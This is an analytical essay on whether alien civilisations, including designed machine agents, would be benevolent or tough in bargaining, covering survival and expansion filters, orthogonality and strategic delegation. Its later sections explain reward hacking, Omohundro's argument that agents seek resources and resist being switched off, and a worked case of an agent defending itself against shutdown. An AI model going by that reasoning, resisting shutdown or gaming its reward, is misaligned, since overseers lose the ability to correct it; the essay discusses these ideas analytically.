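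A bigger problem is that the filter only tests how members of a species treat each other. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue between the science writers Keith Cooper and Paul Gilster, gives two examples of species that would pass it without being kind to us: one that is at peace with itself but malevolent towards life on other planets, and one that is at peace because a dictatorship leaves nobody free to fight. Generosity within a group can even accompany hostility towards outsiders, as it did in Choi and Bowles's simulations of early human groups.

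Fear of retaliation could also keep a species alive. Hanson made a similar point in a 2014 Cato Unbound debate about aliens, which the novelist David Brin opened with *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*. Hanson thinks societies advance partly by learning to fit their behaviour to the situation, so they pick fewer pointless fights but are quicker to take advantage of those who can't fight back. He compares them to academics who are cordial to their equals but write unfair reviews of papers by rivals who can't retaliate. Humans could not retaliate against a civilisation a million years older, so on Hanson's view it might take advantage of them.

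The psychologist Albert Harrison defends the optimistic view with evidence from human history. His chapter opens Douglas Vakoch's 2014 essay collection, *Extraterrestrial Altruism*. Harrison compares a "paranoid" theory, that societies relying on threats and force last longest, with a "pronoid" theory, that democratic and cooperative societies do. He finds that societies have come to treat ever larger groups as insiders, that democracies do not go to war with one another, and that all kinds of violence have declined. He suggests that humanity may be passing through a "technological adolescence", in which its weapons have developed faster than its restraint.

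Of these findings, the growth of the insider group is the most relevant to aliens, because it shows that people can widen the group they count as "us". But so far they have added only other humans. Peace between democracies is also peace between similar states, and the defensive alliances that Harrison mentions are directed against outsiders. Cooper notes that many academics have questioned whether civilisation is becoming more peaceful.

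Brin distrusts the tradition of assuming that advanced aliens are harmless. Soviet doctrine held that they must be altruistic and socialist, and he notes that Russian and other European researchers later dropped the socialism but kept the altruism. Brin's own theory is that most species never reach the stars. In nearly every human society with farming and metals, a small ruling class hoarded wealth and suppressed rivals, which Brin thinks stifled science. If the same happens elsewhere, the civilisations that do reach the stars might mostly be open and competitive.

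Hanson replied that even slow progress is fast enough to produce advanced technology. A thousand doublings of an economy would multiply it by a 1 followed by about 300 zeros. At the growth rate of early farmers, that would take a million years, which is a short time in the galaxy's history. So we can't infer from an alien's technology that it comes from an open society, let alone a kind one.

### Slow growth and diminishing returns

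A species might also survive because it does not want much. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests this as a reason we see no sign of aliens. An expanding civilisation could spread across the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, far less than the age of the galaxy's disk, which is about 10 billion years. The paper suggests that such rapid growth uses up resources and ends in collapse. The surviving civilisations would be those that grow slowly, as some human societies do, and they would not have reached us yet.

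Even if this theory is right, wanting few new resources is not evidence of goodwill. A species like that has less reason to take ours, but it may also be patient, which would make it a tougher bargainer. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that the theory cannot explain why we see no sign of aliens if the limits apply only to some species, and only before they leave home. Any species that escaped the limits could still spread.

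*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) links wealth more directly to kindness. Vallstrom imagines two foragers who each come home with more food than they can use, only one of whom shares with an unlucky neighbour. When their luck turns, the neighbour saves the one who shared, and the other starves. Sharing is a good strategy because the last part of a big haul is worth little to its owner and a great deal to someone who has nothing. Similarly, studies of human well-being find that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Vallstrom concludes that cooperation should increase as a society grows richer, and that very old societies would have no reason to colonise whole galaxies.

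A small calculation shows how much this could matter in a deal with aliens. Suppose that the aliens have 1,000 units of some resource, we have one, and each side values its holding x at ln x. If the aliens give us one unit, they lose ln(1000/999), or about 0.001, and we gain ln 2, or about 0.69. They will make the gift if the weight *a* that they give to our interests satisfies

0.69*a* > 0.001,

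which means that *a* has to be only about 0.0015. A very rich civilisation could therefore be generous while hardly caring about us at all.

If *a* is exactly zero, however, the gift is still a loss to the aliens, so they keep their unit. If *a* is slightly negative, the same arithmetic applies to harm, and aliens with *a* = −0.0015 would give up a unit of their own to halve our holdings. Wealth makes both kindness and cruelty easier, so by itself it gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

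Vallstrom's evidence comes mainly from recent human history. World income per person has risen by about 1,400 per cent since the start of the industrial revolution. Over the past few centuries, murder rates have fallen and people seem to have become less racist and sexist. He also cites experiments in which people gave away a smaller share in dictator games, and refused unfair offers less often in ultimatum games, when there was more money to divide. A given sum is a smaller stake for a richer person, so Vallstrom infers that wealth should make people more generous and readier to punish unfairness.

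The trends don't isolate the effect of wealth, because schooling, policing, the spread of trade and much else changed over the same period. In Henrich's 15 small-scale societies, a person's wealth did not consistently predict how they played. Vallstrom also acknowledges a study that could not show statistically that war deaths per head have declined. This gap is serious because war is the part of the human record closest to dealings with outsiders.

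Some goals also have no diminishing returns. A species that wants to settle as many stars as possible will value the billionth star as much as the first. Even a species with modest tastes may keep expanding if its safety depends on having more resources than its rivals.

Vallstrom's theory also conflicts with Sagan's. Vallstrom thinks that nuclear war and exhausted resources are problems of cooperation, and that evolution makes species good enough at cooperating to avoid them. But if nearly every species avoids destroying itself, self-destruction eliminates few of the hostile ones. So we can't count both arguments at full strength as evidence of benevolence.

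### What expansion rewards

Hanson's 1998 paper describes a filter that works in the opposite direction. He imagines colonies around different stars that each grow for a while and then launch ships, which he calls seeds, to found new colonies further out. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that no central authority controls them, and that an empty star belongs to whoever gets there first.

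Let x be the distance between a colony and the colonies it founds, T the time between the two foundings, and G the average number of new colonies that each one founds. The colonists at the front of the wave will eventually be those who make the speed

x/T

as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or above. If G were greater than 1, some colonists could launch their ships a little earlier, found slightly fewer colonies and pull ahead of everyone else. The front therefore ends up with colonists who only just replace themselves. Of all the ships that a colony launches, one on average founds another colony.

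Suppose two groups set out from the same star and make hops of ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light. The first spends 500 years at each star and the second spends 100. After 60,000 years, the first has travelled 1,000 light years and the second 3,000. The second group has reached a volume of space 27 times as large, so even if the first group kept every star it could reach, it would hold less than 4 per cent of the total. If the first group was slower because it cared about something besides expansion, that concern would be rare among colonists.

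Selection of this kind could act on values within a civilisation and between civilisations. Within a civilisation, groups that care most about expanding gradually gain control of more resources than groups with scruples. Between civilisations, those that started with expansionist values end up with more territory. Selection within a civilisation can probably change values more, because it continues as long as colonists differ and compete. It stops if a civilisation fixes its values before it begins to spread. Hanson (2008) likewise argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly colonists coordinate.

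The number of journeys also affects how much selection changes colonists. *Space races* contrasts the many short journeys Hanson describes with a plan for a few very long ones, which would give selection only a few generations of colonists to act on.

But benevolent colonists need not be slow. A species that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people has the same reason to hurry as one that only wants to spread, because it can't use stars that somebody else has taken. It could expand first and spend its resources on happiness later. Kindness to the inhabitants of other planets may slow it down even less. Vallstrom cites a simulation in which only 0.3 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way have a planet suitable for complex life, so colonists could leave all of those stars alone and still have nearly the whole galaxy to settle.

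Expansion probably selects much more strongly for speed than against benevolence towards us. It would select more strongly against a species whose kindness took a lot of time or resources, such as one that stopped at each inhabited planet to help.

In the 2014 debate, Hanson and Barkow disagreed about how much selection would change an old species. Hanson expects very old aliens to be patient, selfish about whatever unit reproduces, and neither friendly nor hostile in general. He thinks they would ask in detail what humans could do to help or hurt them. Barkow answered that time alone does not change a species, citing sharks, which have existed for 450 million years. He doubts that any species would want descendants with minds alien to its own. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect wisdom from age, since ancient xenophobes might just have become very efficient at extermination. Hanson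 replied that new technology changes the environment to which creatures adapt, and that only very strong coordination could stop selection, including selection among designed successors.

Some people expect aliens to resemble us because they think the first spacefarers had to win a series of contests. On this view, life based on carbon and water got further than life with other chemistries, and it got furthest on planets whose climate stayed suitable for long periods. A social, tool-using species then came to dominate its planet. Within that species, power passed first to groups in the regions with the best farmland and energy, then to the societies that were best at science and trade. Each contest leaves fewer kinds of winner, so the species that reach space should have much in common.

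The argument's early steps are plausible, because chemistry is the same everywhere. The later steps generalize from the history of one species, which risks producing just-so stories. The argument also rests only on reasons to expect similarity, with no search for reasons against it. Even if it succeeds, it implies that aliens would be about as benevolent as the humans who won such contests, often by conquest.

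### A signal or a visit

The expansion filter applies to aliens who reach us, but Cowen's aliens have only sent a signal, which a species could do for a million years without leaving home. In Hanson's model, expanding colonists are also unlikely to hold a conversation, because few of them stay far behind the front, and those who do care more about catching up than talking.

A powerful beacon built for others to find is some evidence of its builders' benevolence. Frank Drake, who pioneered radio searches for aliens, argues in the foreword to Vakoch's book that Earth's radio signals are rapidly becoming fainter as cable and satellites replace big television transmitters. If other civilisations fade in the same way, we may detect only those that choose to spend resources on being detected, and he thinks altruism could be their motive.

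Cooper is more doubtful that anyone would make the effort. Aliens are not our relatives, and if they hoped for a favour in return, a reply from another star could take centuries and might never come. He mentions other possible motives for a beacon, such as spreading a religion or leaving a last message before extinction. A beacon should therefore raise our estimate of benevolence, but perhaps not by much, and a signal that leaked out by accident should not raise it at all.

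We have found no beacons, which Brin takes as evidence against the hope that older civilisations are trying to help younger ones. He argues that the older civilisations are either absent or keeping quiet because they know something we don't. But searches have covered very little of the sky for very little time, and Vakoch suggests that aliens may be leaving us alone to avoid interfering with our development.

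Vakoch and Hanson also disagreed about whether we should transmit first. Vakoch favours it, partly because older civilisations should be better than we are at working out a stranger's message. Hanson guesses that a transmission is less than 100 times as likely to bring helpful information as extermination, and that extermination would be at least 1,000 times as bad as the information would be good. Someone who thinks friendly aliens greatly outnumber hostile ones could therefore still oppose transmitting.

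Harold Geller makes the boldest claim about visiting aliens, calling them "Likely Altruists" in the title of his chapter in Vakoch's book. Visitors have passed two filters: they have survived, which on Sagan's argument suggests benevolence, but they have also travelled, which may suggest the opposite. Their benevolence is therefore harder to estimate than that of any other aliens.

Superior technology also affects how much aliens can gain from us, which matters if they are egoists who cooperate only to gain from trade. Hanson expects very old aliens to learn little of general use from us, though they might want to know about local matters such as our fashions. Advanced aliens may therefore be less likely to cooperate even if they are no less kind.

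### What human first contacts can show

People who fear contact often point to what happened when Europeans reached the Americas and Oceania. Many of these encounters ended in conquest, usually by the side with better ships and weapons. This is good evidence that technological superiority does not guarantee kindness, but much weaker evidence about how often advanced species are hostile.

One reason is that historians can only study contacts that took place. Societies that stayed home initiated none, so the record mostly describes people who had a motive to cross an ocean, such as land, gold or converts. At best, we can use it to predict the behavior of colonists, but not of aliens who only contact us by radio.

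Much of the damage also came from diseases such as measles and smallpox, which helped Europeans take over the Americas and Oceania and which the newcomers often spread unintentionally. Radio contact can't spread germs. The killings also don't show what the average member of the stronger society wanted, since a few hotheads or an unscrupulous trader could start a war that cautious leaders on both sides had hoped to avoid. A single alien message might likewise come from a faction.

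All of these encounters were between humans, so however many there were, they are evidence of how only one intelligent species treats outsiders. They do illustrate how little a right to refuse a deal protects people once the other side can take their land by force.

### Combining the filters

Imagine 1,200 civilisations, half of them benevolent towards outsiders. Half of the benevolent ones survive, which leaves 300, and a quarter of the others survive, which leaves 150. This is a survival filter of two to one in favour of benevolence. Then suppose that one in six of the benevolent survivors spreads to other stars, compared with one in two of the rest. That leaves 50 benevolent colonisers and 75 others, so the expansion filter is three to one against benevolence. The chance that a coloniser is benevolent is 50 out of 125, or 40 per cent. In odds, the calculation is

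1 × 2 × ⅓ = ⅔,

or two to three.

All of these numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the answer changes when they are varied. The last column starts from a 10 per cent chance of benevolence instead of 50 per cent.

| Case | Survival filter | Expansion filter | Chance of benevolence from even odds | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonists | 2 to 1 for | 3 to 1 against | 40% | 7% |
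| Colonists, if survival takes only peace at home | None | 3 to 1 against | 25% | 4% |
| Colonists, if sparing inhabited planets hardly slows them | 2 to 1 for | 1.1 to 1 against | 65% | 17% |
| A radio signal from a species that stayed at home | 2 to 1 for | None | 67% | 18% |

The multiplication is valid only if the three-to-one figure describes species that have already survived. If species survive mainly by growing slowly, as Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest, there may be very few colonisers of either kind.

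A starting probability of 10 per cent for benevolence may be more accurate than 50 per cent, because in the evolutionary models natural selection did not directly favour kindness to unrelated strangers. With that starting point, benevolence remains unlikely even in the table's most favourable case. For it to become more likely than not, benevolent species would have to be more than nine times as likely to survive as other species. With the risks of self-destruction assumed earlier, the danger would have to last more than 4,000 years, and fewer than one in eight benevolent species would survive.

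## What it means for an agent's goals that it was designed

Cowen next supposes that the aliens are robots and that we know only that somebody once designed them. The earlier arguments about patience, fairness and kindness relied on natural selection either to produce a trait or to remove the species that lacked it. A designer can ignore what selection would have favoured, so we have to ask what designers want and how often they get it.

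### How likely the other side is to be a machine

Some writers think most alien civilisations consist of robots. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, starts from three premises. Intelligent life could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. A technological civilisation lasts at least a century, as ours has, and probably much longer. Over long periods, culture changes a species far faster than biology does. Dick adds an "Intelligence Principle": any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, because a society that doesn't will fall behind. He expects a civilisation to become a mixture of living things and machines about a century after it invents computers, and to consist of machines after about a thousand years. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, only one in a million is biological at any given time.

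That figure depends on the billion-year lifespan. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, one in ten would be biological. The figure depends even more on the assumption that every civilisation makes the change. If half of them never did and lasted just as long, about half of all civilisations would be biological, however long they lasted.

In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider bases her argument on the advantages machines have over biological minds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Engineers could also copy a machine mind, back it up and send it on journeys that would kill an animal. Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because some of these minds might be greatly enhanced living brains. This complicates Cowen's question, since a species that rebuilt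 its own brains in silicon could keep the goals evolution gave it, and we would then be dealing with a machine whose goals nobody had chosen.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) estimates how likely artificial and biological intelligence are each to dominate the Milky Way. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of planets with life. De Visscher drew each factor at random many thousands of times, for both biological and artificial civilisations. In his main scenario, artificial intelligence was dominant in 48 per cent of runs and biological intelligence in 16 per cent, while the rest had neither.

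However, De Visscher counted artificial intelligence as dominant whenever it existed, because he assumed that machines spread faster. In another scenario, living civilisations lasted as long as machine ones and were about 100 times as numerous. Artificial intelligence was still dominant in 48 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for biological intelligence. But a signal from a random civilisation in such a galaxy would almost certainly come from living beings.

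Others doubt that the change usually happens. In reply to Schneider, a post on the blog Conscious Entities suggests that the West's five centuries of steady innovation may be an anomaly, and that other civilisations may resemble an ancient Egypt that never discovered electricity. But such a civilisation could not have sent us a radio signal. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that machines probably remain tools, since otherwise we would see them colonising the galaxy. But we might not notice them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a machine civilisation could do most of its computing at home and, as insurance, send nearby stars only probes and archives that take few resources.

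A more abstract objection starts from our own place among observers. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* points out that if huge civilisations contain most observers, we should expect to live in one, and we don't. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses similar reasoning against the existence of future machine minds. Both arguments treat us as a random draw from all observers, an assumption Gelman rejected in his debate with Simpson. The argument about machines also fails if they are not conscious, which Schneider thinks possible, because they would then not count as observers.

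Any aliens we hear from are probably much older than we are, so we should take seriously the possibility that they are machines. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) goes further and calls it reasonable to assume that any existing aliens became postbiological long ago. That is too confident, because nobody has observed even one civilisation complete the change.

### What the designers wanted

Designers might build an agent to serve them, succeed them, fight, or explore. Dick gives examples of each, several from science fiction.

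Isaac Asimov's robots are servants, bound by laws that forbid them to harm humans, but those laws would not protect an alien. A servant treats strangers as its makers told it to, and its makers may have given it no instructions about strangers. It might also have no authority to depart from its instructions in a negotiation, so we would in effect be bargaining with its absent makers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined machines as "mind children", heirs their makers could be proud of. Designers who want heirs will presumably try to pass on their own values, so our best guess is that the heirs will treat strangers as the designers would. In this case, learning that the aliens are robots changes our expectations least.

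Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers are machines built to find life and destroy it. We would have nothing to offer such a machine, because it wants us dead, and it would talk to us only to deceive us. Real weapons usually have narrower purposes. A machine built to fight one enemy might ignore us, as long as we didn't resemble that enemy.

An explorer is probably the best trading partner, because it wants information, which is all we can trade by radio. Dick expects machine civilisations to study younger cultures but to prefer receiving signals to sending them. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that self-replicating probes would mutate and consume everything they reached. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* attributes this fear to "biological bias", arguing that critics accept that the machines are intelligent but imagine them without the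 judgement that intelligence would bring.

We are more likely to hear from some kinds of robots than others. Many servants would stay near their makers, and a well-designed weapon would keep quiet. A robot that starts a conversation is therefore more likely than the average robot to be an explorer or a servant sent to negotiate. A negotiator's makers may have given it goals that help it bargain.

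### Intended and achieved goals

Even if we knew what goals the designers intended, we would not know what goals the agent actually has. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he would still need to eat. He also retells Yudkowsky's example of a powerful machine that is built to make people happy and measures happiness by counting smiles. The machine could get the highest count by filling the universe with tiny smiling faces.

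Engineers see milder versions of this when they train programs by rewarding success. A program may find a loophole that earns the reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. Institutions have the same trouble with people. Scientists judged by how many papers they publish tend to publish more papers with less in each.

Evolution also gives animals goals that are imperfect substitutes for what helps them survive and reproduce. Animals like sweet fruit because it is usually nourishing, although some of it is poisonous. But natural selection keeps removing animals that make the same mistake systematically, whereas a designer has to notice the mistake and correct it. Designers are most likely to notice mistakes in situations they have tested, and they can't have tested their robots on humans. The robots may therefore behave as intended at home but quite differently when they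 meet us. That need not be bad for us, because robots built to do harm may fail to harm us, just as robots built to help may fail to help us.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Natural selection would eliminate an animal that cared only about paperclips, but a designer could build such a machine, perhaps by accident. If Bostrom is right, designed agents could have a much wider range of goals than evolved ones.

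Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to kindness in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that empathy began with using one's own brain as a model to predict others, the same habit Yudkowsky blames for anthropomorphism. The brain does not fully separate imagined feelings from felt ones, so we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. Over time, feelings that had evolved for allies, mates and relatives blurred into a more general goodwill.

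Aliens who were better at mathematics before they began to live in large groups might have evolved to calculate that one individual shares half of their genes and another an eighth, instead of developing a warmth that could extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings like us. They think kindness is much less likely to appear by itself in an artificial mind than in an alien one, because an artificial mind has no similar brain to use as a model and has to learn about others from scratch. They compare expecting an artificial mind to become kind by itself with expecting a robot arm to contain blood because human arms do.

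Their account of empathy is a guess, as they acknowledge, and it could be a just-so story of the kind Oesterheld warns against. The animal experiments also suggest that kindness is less of an accident than they imply, since marmosets and humans both help others unprompted and both share infant care. But this supports their conclusion about machines, because if kindness depends on how a species raises its young, an agent that had no infancy lacks that reason to be kind.

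Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks that intelligence and values evolved together. An intelligent agent can't consider everything it might do. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in roughly

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has no fixed list of moves at all. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, such as food and danger. Heylighen thinks that language models, the programs behind chatbots, cope because they learn human values along with human knowledge when they learn to predict human writing. If someone asked one to design the best possible paperclip factory, he argues, it would not propose using people as raw material.

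Chess also shows the limits of this argument. Chess programs beat every human player, and their only goal is to win. They can't examine every line of play either, so they use that goal to pick out the promising ones. Heylighen would reply that chess is a closed world, and he may be right that an agent in an open one needs many values to guide it. But those values need not be kind, since a spider's attention is very well organised around what matters to spiders.

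His example of language models is more useful for Cowen's question. If an alien's designers trained it on their own records, it probably absorbed some of their values, including their attitude to outsiders. We could then learn more from how they built it than from how clever it is.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* makes a different criticism, that the orthogonality thesis covers which goals are possible but not how common they are. Suppose two machines start with equal resources, and one wants to make as many paperclips as possible while the other wants to make as many spaceships as possible. The spaceship builder would soon win any conflict and spread its values further. A designer may give an agent almost any goal, but we are more likely to meet agents whose goals helped them last or spread.

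### Subgoals that most goals share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. A machine can't make paperclips or prove theorems after somebody switches it off, and it can usually do more of either with extra energy and better knowledge. A machine that can plan therefore has reason to protect itself, acquire resources, become more intelligent and remove obstacles, even if it has no survival instinct.

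If Omohundro is right, we could bargain with a designed agent without knowing what it ultimately wanted. We could offer it information, or safety from something we controlled, and it would probably value either one. Like any egoist, though, it would keep an agreement only as long as doing so served its goal.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced aliens to be machines and gives two reasons for them to attack us: to get resources before a rival does, and to remove a possible threat. In one of his games, Earth either broadcasts or stays silent, and aliens who hear a broadcast can reply, keep quiet or strike. If they strike, Earth gets −1 and they gain something for removing a danger. Every other outcome gives both sides zero, so aliens who hear a broadcast strike.

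The zeros decide this result, because they make peaceful contact worthless and attacks free. Let g be what the aliens gain in safety by striking, c what the attack is likely to cost them, and v the value to them of dealing with us. They should strike only if

g − c > v.

Naudé notes that an attack might reveal the attacker's position to others, which would increase c. His game applies equally to living aliens and machines. It shows how dangerous a stranger can be when it fears us and has nothing to gain from us, but it gives no extra reason to fear a stranger because somebody designed it.

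Heylighen doubts that any agent could pursue such subgoals without limit. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, software bugs and sunspots. If it replaced its wooden parts with metal to stop the termites, it would then face rust. This is a good objection to the idea of an agent that foresees everything, but a weaker one to Omohundro's argument, because an agent can want more energy without planning for every sunspot.

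How far an agent pursues these subgoals depends on its final goal. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, while one that has to prove a single theorem has little use for resources beyond what the proof takes. Designers can also limit how much an agent may acquire, if they think to do so and the limit works.

### Menezes's agent that stops

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that we should expect only evolved agents to have a will to survive. Hunger, fear and the desire for status exist because they helped earlier generations survive. A designed agent instead has a utility function, a rule someone wrote to score each outcome. Menezes thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually find a way to change that rule.

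He illustrates this with a sliding puzzle, in which a player moves eight numbered tiles around a grid of nine squares until they are in order. After n steps, the agent's score is

100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not.

In Menezes's example, an agent can solve a tile puzzle in two steps and score 98. But if it can rewrite its utility function, it can give every arrangement a score of infinity. No solution can beat that, so it makes the change, leaves the tiles alone and never does anything again. He concludes that every designed superintelligence will end this way unless it becomes part of an evolutionary process.

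We can test this by asking which function the agent uses when it decides whether to make the change. Suppose that rewriting the function takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order. That scores −1 under the original function, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The infinite score exists only under the new function, which the agent has not yet adopted, so an agent that still has its original goal will solve the puzzle.

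For Menezes to be right, the agent would have to care about the score itself and not the tiles. Reward hacking suggests that training may sometimes produce agents rather like that. Even so, they might not stop. Suppose such an agent can give itself at most 100 points a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off. It can expect about 50 years of points, or 5,000 in total. If it could reduce the risk to 1 per cent, it could expect 10,000, so it has a strong reason to defend itself. It would then want to survive for the reason Omohundro gave, even though it had never evolved.

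The original puzzle shows that some designed agents would lack the motive to persist. An agent with the puzzle's scoring function has reason to keep running until the tiles are in order, but after that every further step lowers its score. Menezes is therefore right that a designed agent need not want to persist, but his argument does not show that all designed agents will end up doing nothing.

For someone who has received a signal, the designed agents that become inert hardly matter. Even if 999 in 1,000 did, the sender would be one of the rest. Menezes also allows that an agent might start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its goals. He thinks this is more likely if its designers protected those goals well, because the agent would then have more time to start one.

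### Which human traits would remain

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that aggression, attachment to territory and favouritism towards relatives would lose their basis once beings reproduced by copying themselves. It therefore expects machine societies to be more peaceful than living ones. Heylighen likewise sees no reason for a machine to crave status or power. A machine might still fight over resources if it calculated that fighting was worthwhile, but it would have no anger or pride to keep it fighting once that changed.

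There would also be no evolutionary reason to expect a machine to have other human traits that matter in bargaining. In the evolutionary models, a taste for refusing low offers spread because it brought those who had it better offers or more offspring. Without such a history, a machine would probably accept anything better than what it would get without a deal, unless its designers had made it stubborn. Robson and Samuelson's theory links impatience to death rates and population growth, and neither need apply to a machine. Its designers could make it as patient as they liked, or give it a deadline that made it very impatient.

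Empathy is harder to build into a machine. Schneider thinks a machine may value us more if it is conscious, because it could recognise in us something it knows in itself. But designers might avoid building conscious machines so that they are not accused of keeping slaves. However, she expects many alien machines to be modelled on their makers' brains. Designers who copied a brain without fully understanding it could accidentally pass on spite or sympathy.

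Benevolence towards outsiders would most likely have to be put in on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of designing species are benevolent to outsiders, that all of these try to make their machines so, and that half of them succeed. Suppose also that 1 per cent of all other machines turn out benevolent by accident. The chance that a machine is benevolent is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6 per cent,

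which is lower than the chance for its makers. But designers can also give a machine qualities that they lack themselves. If a fifth of the other species built benevolent machines too, perhaps because strangers trade more readily with them, and half of these also succeeded, the chance would rise to about 15 per cent.

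## Models of agents designed to bargain for someone else

A selfish species might build a benevolent machine because strangers would trade more readily with it. The makers would deliberately give the machine goals that differ from their own, and they would gain from the difference. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing the goals of an agent who will act for you because of how others will respond to them. They developed the theory for company managers and diplomats, but it applies to any agent that bargains for whoever built or hired it.

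### The advantage of being bound

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

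The bet is useless unless the seller can see it. The third party must also be hard to reach, because otherwise the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet.

A bargaining agent can do the same job as the bet. The agent can have instructions that nobody can change in time, like Schelling's messenger whose employer is too far away to send new orders. It can also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A robot negotiator could be bound in both ways. Its makers can't easily overrule it from light years away, but if they are close by, its commitments last only as long as they don't intervene.

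### A machine with a minimum share

The ultimatum game shows what a designer can gain. Suppose the responder is a machine whose designer sets m, the smallest share it will accept, before play begins. The designer cares only about how large a share the machine gets.

If the proposer can see m, its best offer is exactly m, as long as the remaining 1 − m is more than the proposer would get without a deal. Call that fallback d. The designer should therefore set m just below

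1 − d.

If the proposer's fallback is worth a fifth of the prize, the machine gets almost 80 per cent, whereas a responder known to accept anything would get next to nothing. The machine never has to carry out its threat, so the designer loses nothing by making it tough.

If the proposer can't see m, its offer can't depend on m. Suppose it offers 30 per cent. A machine with a minimum of 30 per cent or less gets 30 per cent, and one with a higher minimum gets nothing, so the designer can no longer gain by raising m.

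The offer still depends on what proposers expect. If they expect machines to refuse anything below 30 per cent, they offer 30 per cent, and no designer gains by choosing a lower minimum. The same is true of 10 or 90 per cent. So designers as a group may benefit from a reputation for building tough machines, but no single designer gains by adding to it.

Partial visibility restores some of the gain, as in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model of evolving thresholds. Suppose proposers have no fallback and can read the machine's setting, m, with probability p. A designer who sets m close to 1 gets nearly everything when the proposer can read it and perhaps nothing otherwise, for an average of about p. If proposers can read the setting 40 per cent of the time, a designer can guarantee an average of about 40 per cent.

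### When both sides design

The advantage may disappear if both sides design their negotiators. In its research agenda on avoiding conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can check the other's choice until later, both may lock in the demand, making a deal impossible.

How often this happens depends on how greedy the tough machines are. Suppose each designer can build a tough machine, which demands 60 per cent and never gives way, or a flexible one. A flexible machine accepts 40 per cent from a tough one and splits equally with another flexible one. Two tough machines get nothing. If a share q of the machines on the other side are tough, the average results, as percentages of the prize, are

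60(1 − q) for a tough machine and 50 − 10q for a flexible one.

The two types do equally well when q is one fifth. If designers keep building whichever type does better, the share of tough machines should settle at about that level. Then 4 per cent of negotiations fail, and everyone averages 48 per cent. If tough machines demand 80 per cent instead, q rises to three fifths, 36 per cent of negotiations fail, and everyone averages 32 per cent. The designers would all get 50 per cent if nobody could build a tough machine.

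Schelling described a similar danger for people who bargain by letter and are bound once they sign. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the two sides were 100 light years apart and committed themselves less than a century apart, neither would know of the other's commitment when making its own. Schelling added that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because the other side's announcements can't deter it from committing itself.

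Bargaining can still end well when both sides try to commit to their demands. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties who are committed because conceding carries a penalty, and the strength of their commitment depends on what they demand. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, but two civilisations in first contact would be about as unfamiliar with each other as bargainers can be.

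### Managers whose goals differ from their owners'

A designer doesn't always want a tough agent. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two competing firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first chooses how to reward a manager, who will try to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

The managers see each other's incentives and then decide how much to produce. A manager with α below 1 acts as though production costs were α times their true level, and so produces more. The rival manager, expecting a lower price, responds by producing less.

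For example, suppose that the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and that each unit costs 40 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results:

| Incentives | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| Only the first owner rewards sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
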